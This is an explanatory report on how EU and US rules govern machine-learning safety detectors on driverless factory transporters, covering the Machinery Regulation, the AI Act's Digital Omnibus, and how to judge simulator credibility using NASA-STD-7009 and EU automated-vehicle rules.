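The Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It requires driverless mobile machines to work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles nearby, or both, depending on the risk assessment. Because the devices must detect any obstacle that could create a risk, a scanner suits the requirement at least as well as a detector that recognises people.

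Most machine manufacturers may assess their own products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that a third party must assess products in six higher-risk categories. Two of these categories concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. For built-in systems, the third party assesses only the learned system, not the whole machine.

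It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a detector whose weights no longer change after training. On a narrow reading it does not, because the detector's behaviour stays fixed. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that a model with fixed parameters may still qualify if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek is a certification company and would gain work from the broader reading. The European Commission's guide may settle the question, but IBF Solutions, a consultancy for machine manufacturers, describes the chapters available so far as drafts that may still change.

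The answer may matter less because a separate list in the regulation covers all protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. Manufacturers of these devices can avoid an outside assessment only if they fully apply recognised European standards that cover the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes that no such standards on AI are available yet for machinery. A camera that is sold to protect people and uses a learned detector would therefore probably need an independent assessment either way, whereas a laser scanner has an established standard.

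The European Union's Machinery Regulation neither names nor excludes simulation in its list of technical documents. The manufacturer's technical file must contain test reports and, if sensor data control safety-related operations, a description "where appropriate" of the system's limitations, data, testing and validation. Results from simulated runs can go in both. In the usual form of independent assessment, the assessor also examines a real specimen of the machine and can ask for more specimens to test, so a manufacturer cannot get approval with simulation alone.

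A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard, so a ceiling camera system that only sends a stop command when it detects someone would be unsafe. The transporter should instead drive only while it receives a regular signal. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the software must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. The plant needs the images as well, because a worker the system missed would not appear in a log of decisions alone.

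A company that builds machinery for its own use counts as a manufacturer under the regulation, so Volvo would presumably have a manufacturer's duties for transporters that it builds and runs itself. A plant that alters a purchased machine can also take on those duties if the original manufacturer did not plan the change and the change increases the risk and requires new protective measures. Retraining a detector does not automatically meet these conditions, but a plant that retrains one for a safety function should check whether they are met before it switches the machine back on.

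### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for high-risk systems, including some safety components. Until this summer, machinery was due to come under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this and postponed the high-risk duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
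| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force and moves machinery out of the group directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including independent assessment of certain learned safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the uses listed in the AI Act, such as some systems for managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in other regulated products, and equivalent requirements must apply under the Machinery Regulation |

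The Commission has to write those equivalent requirements and add them to the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, but that the effect depends on the Commission's text. For about a year and a half, assessors may have to judge learned safety functions under general machinery requirements. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, where these exist and cover the requirement.

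The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety function to one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Its preamble excludes systems that serve only efficiency, convenience or automation, which seems to exclude a detector that only helps a transporter avoid abrupt scanner stops. But the definition of a safety component still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a manufacturer cannot exclude a detector just by calling it a productivity tool. A detector whose output can shorten the scanner's field should count as a safety component.

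Member states may now also allow tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before approval. The developer must agree a test plan with the authority and meet conditions taken from the AI Act, including informed consent from the people involved. This could help teams that need data from a working plant, but only in countries that set up such a scheme.

### Practice in the United States

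The United States does not generally require government approval of factory robots before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, who must guard dangerous machines and keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so inspectors apply these general rules.

Industry standards provide the technical detail. ANSI/A3 R15.06, revised in 2025, adopts the new ISO 10218, while R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots and B56.5 covers driverless guided vehicles. These standards are voluntary, but customers can require them by contract, and OSHA can cite them as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard. A manufacturer may also pay an independent laboratory to certify a robot.

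A machine sold in both markets may therefore have much the same scanner and brakes, and the main difference is who has to see the evidence and when. A European manufacturer of a learned safety function will have to convince an outside assessor before selling it. An American employer may first have to explain its simulated tests after an accident, to an inspector or a court. That gives the employer reason to keep good records, but there may be no outside check for defeaters before employees work near the machine.

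### Judging the simulator itself

An assessor who receives 10,000 simulated passes has to decide how far to trust the simulator, a process engineers call credibility assessment. NASA developed a standard for it, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, published it in 2008 and last revised it in 2024. The original version scores a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including the quality of its inputs, the uncertainty of its results, its history of use and the qualifications of the people running it. The overall score is the lowest of the eight, so a simulation with guessed inputs scores low even if its renderer is well tested.

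One of the factors is validation, or comparison with reality. Its levels translate fairly easily to a simulator for the ceiling camera:

| Level | Evidence NASA asks for | Example for a factory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough evidence | Nobody has compared the simulator with anything |
| 1 | The model agrees with simple references | A measured point on the floor appears at the right pixel |
| 2 | Results agree with experiments or other simulations on simple problems | Two simulators agree about one worker in an empty aisle |
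| 3 | Results agree with experiments on the problem of interest | Scenes staged in the hall give the same results |
| 4 | Results agree with real-world data | Predictions match the detector's record in ordinary work |

SIMLAN's developers have matched its virtual cameras to Volvo's but have not published a comparison of a detector's results on real and simulated images, so it would probably reach level 1 for testing recognition. Paired tests could raise it to level 3. However, the scale is coarse, because a team with 20 pairs and a team with 2,000 could both claim level 3, although only the second could estimate a useful upper limit on the rate of false passes.

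The EU regulation on approving fully automated road vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, lets manufacturers use simulated tests if they show that the simulation is credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operating domain. The manufacturer must document the whole chain of simulation tools and validate it against physical tests.

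Factory machinery appears to have no equivalent. The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles that have their own approval rules, and the rules for automated road vehicles do not cover a transporter that stays inside a plant. The closest provision covers the description of testing and validation in the technical file, but it sets no criteria for a simulator. Hawkins describes a related requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, under which developers must identify differences between the development environment and the final one and evaluate their effect on safety. This requirement does not apply to factories, though it would be useful there too.

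A factory team can voluntarily adopt the road-vehicle scheme and give the assessor a file organised under the scheme's five properties. For the ceiling camera, the file would include the calibration measurements, the simulator's version history, the delays on the real computer and the results of every paired scene. The assessor would still have to decide how many false passes are acceptable. Neither NASA's standard nor the European vehicle rules set a general limit, because the acceptable number depends on what else protects the worker when the simulator is wrong.
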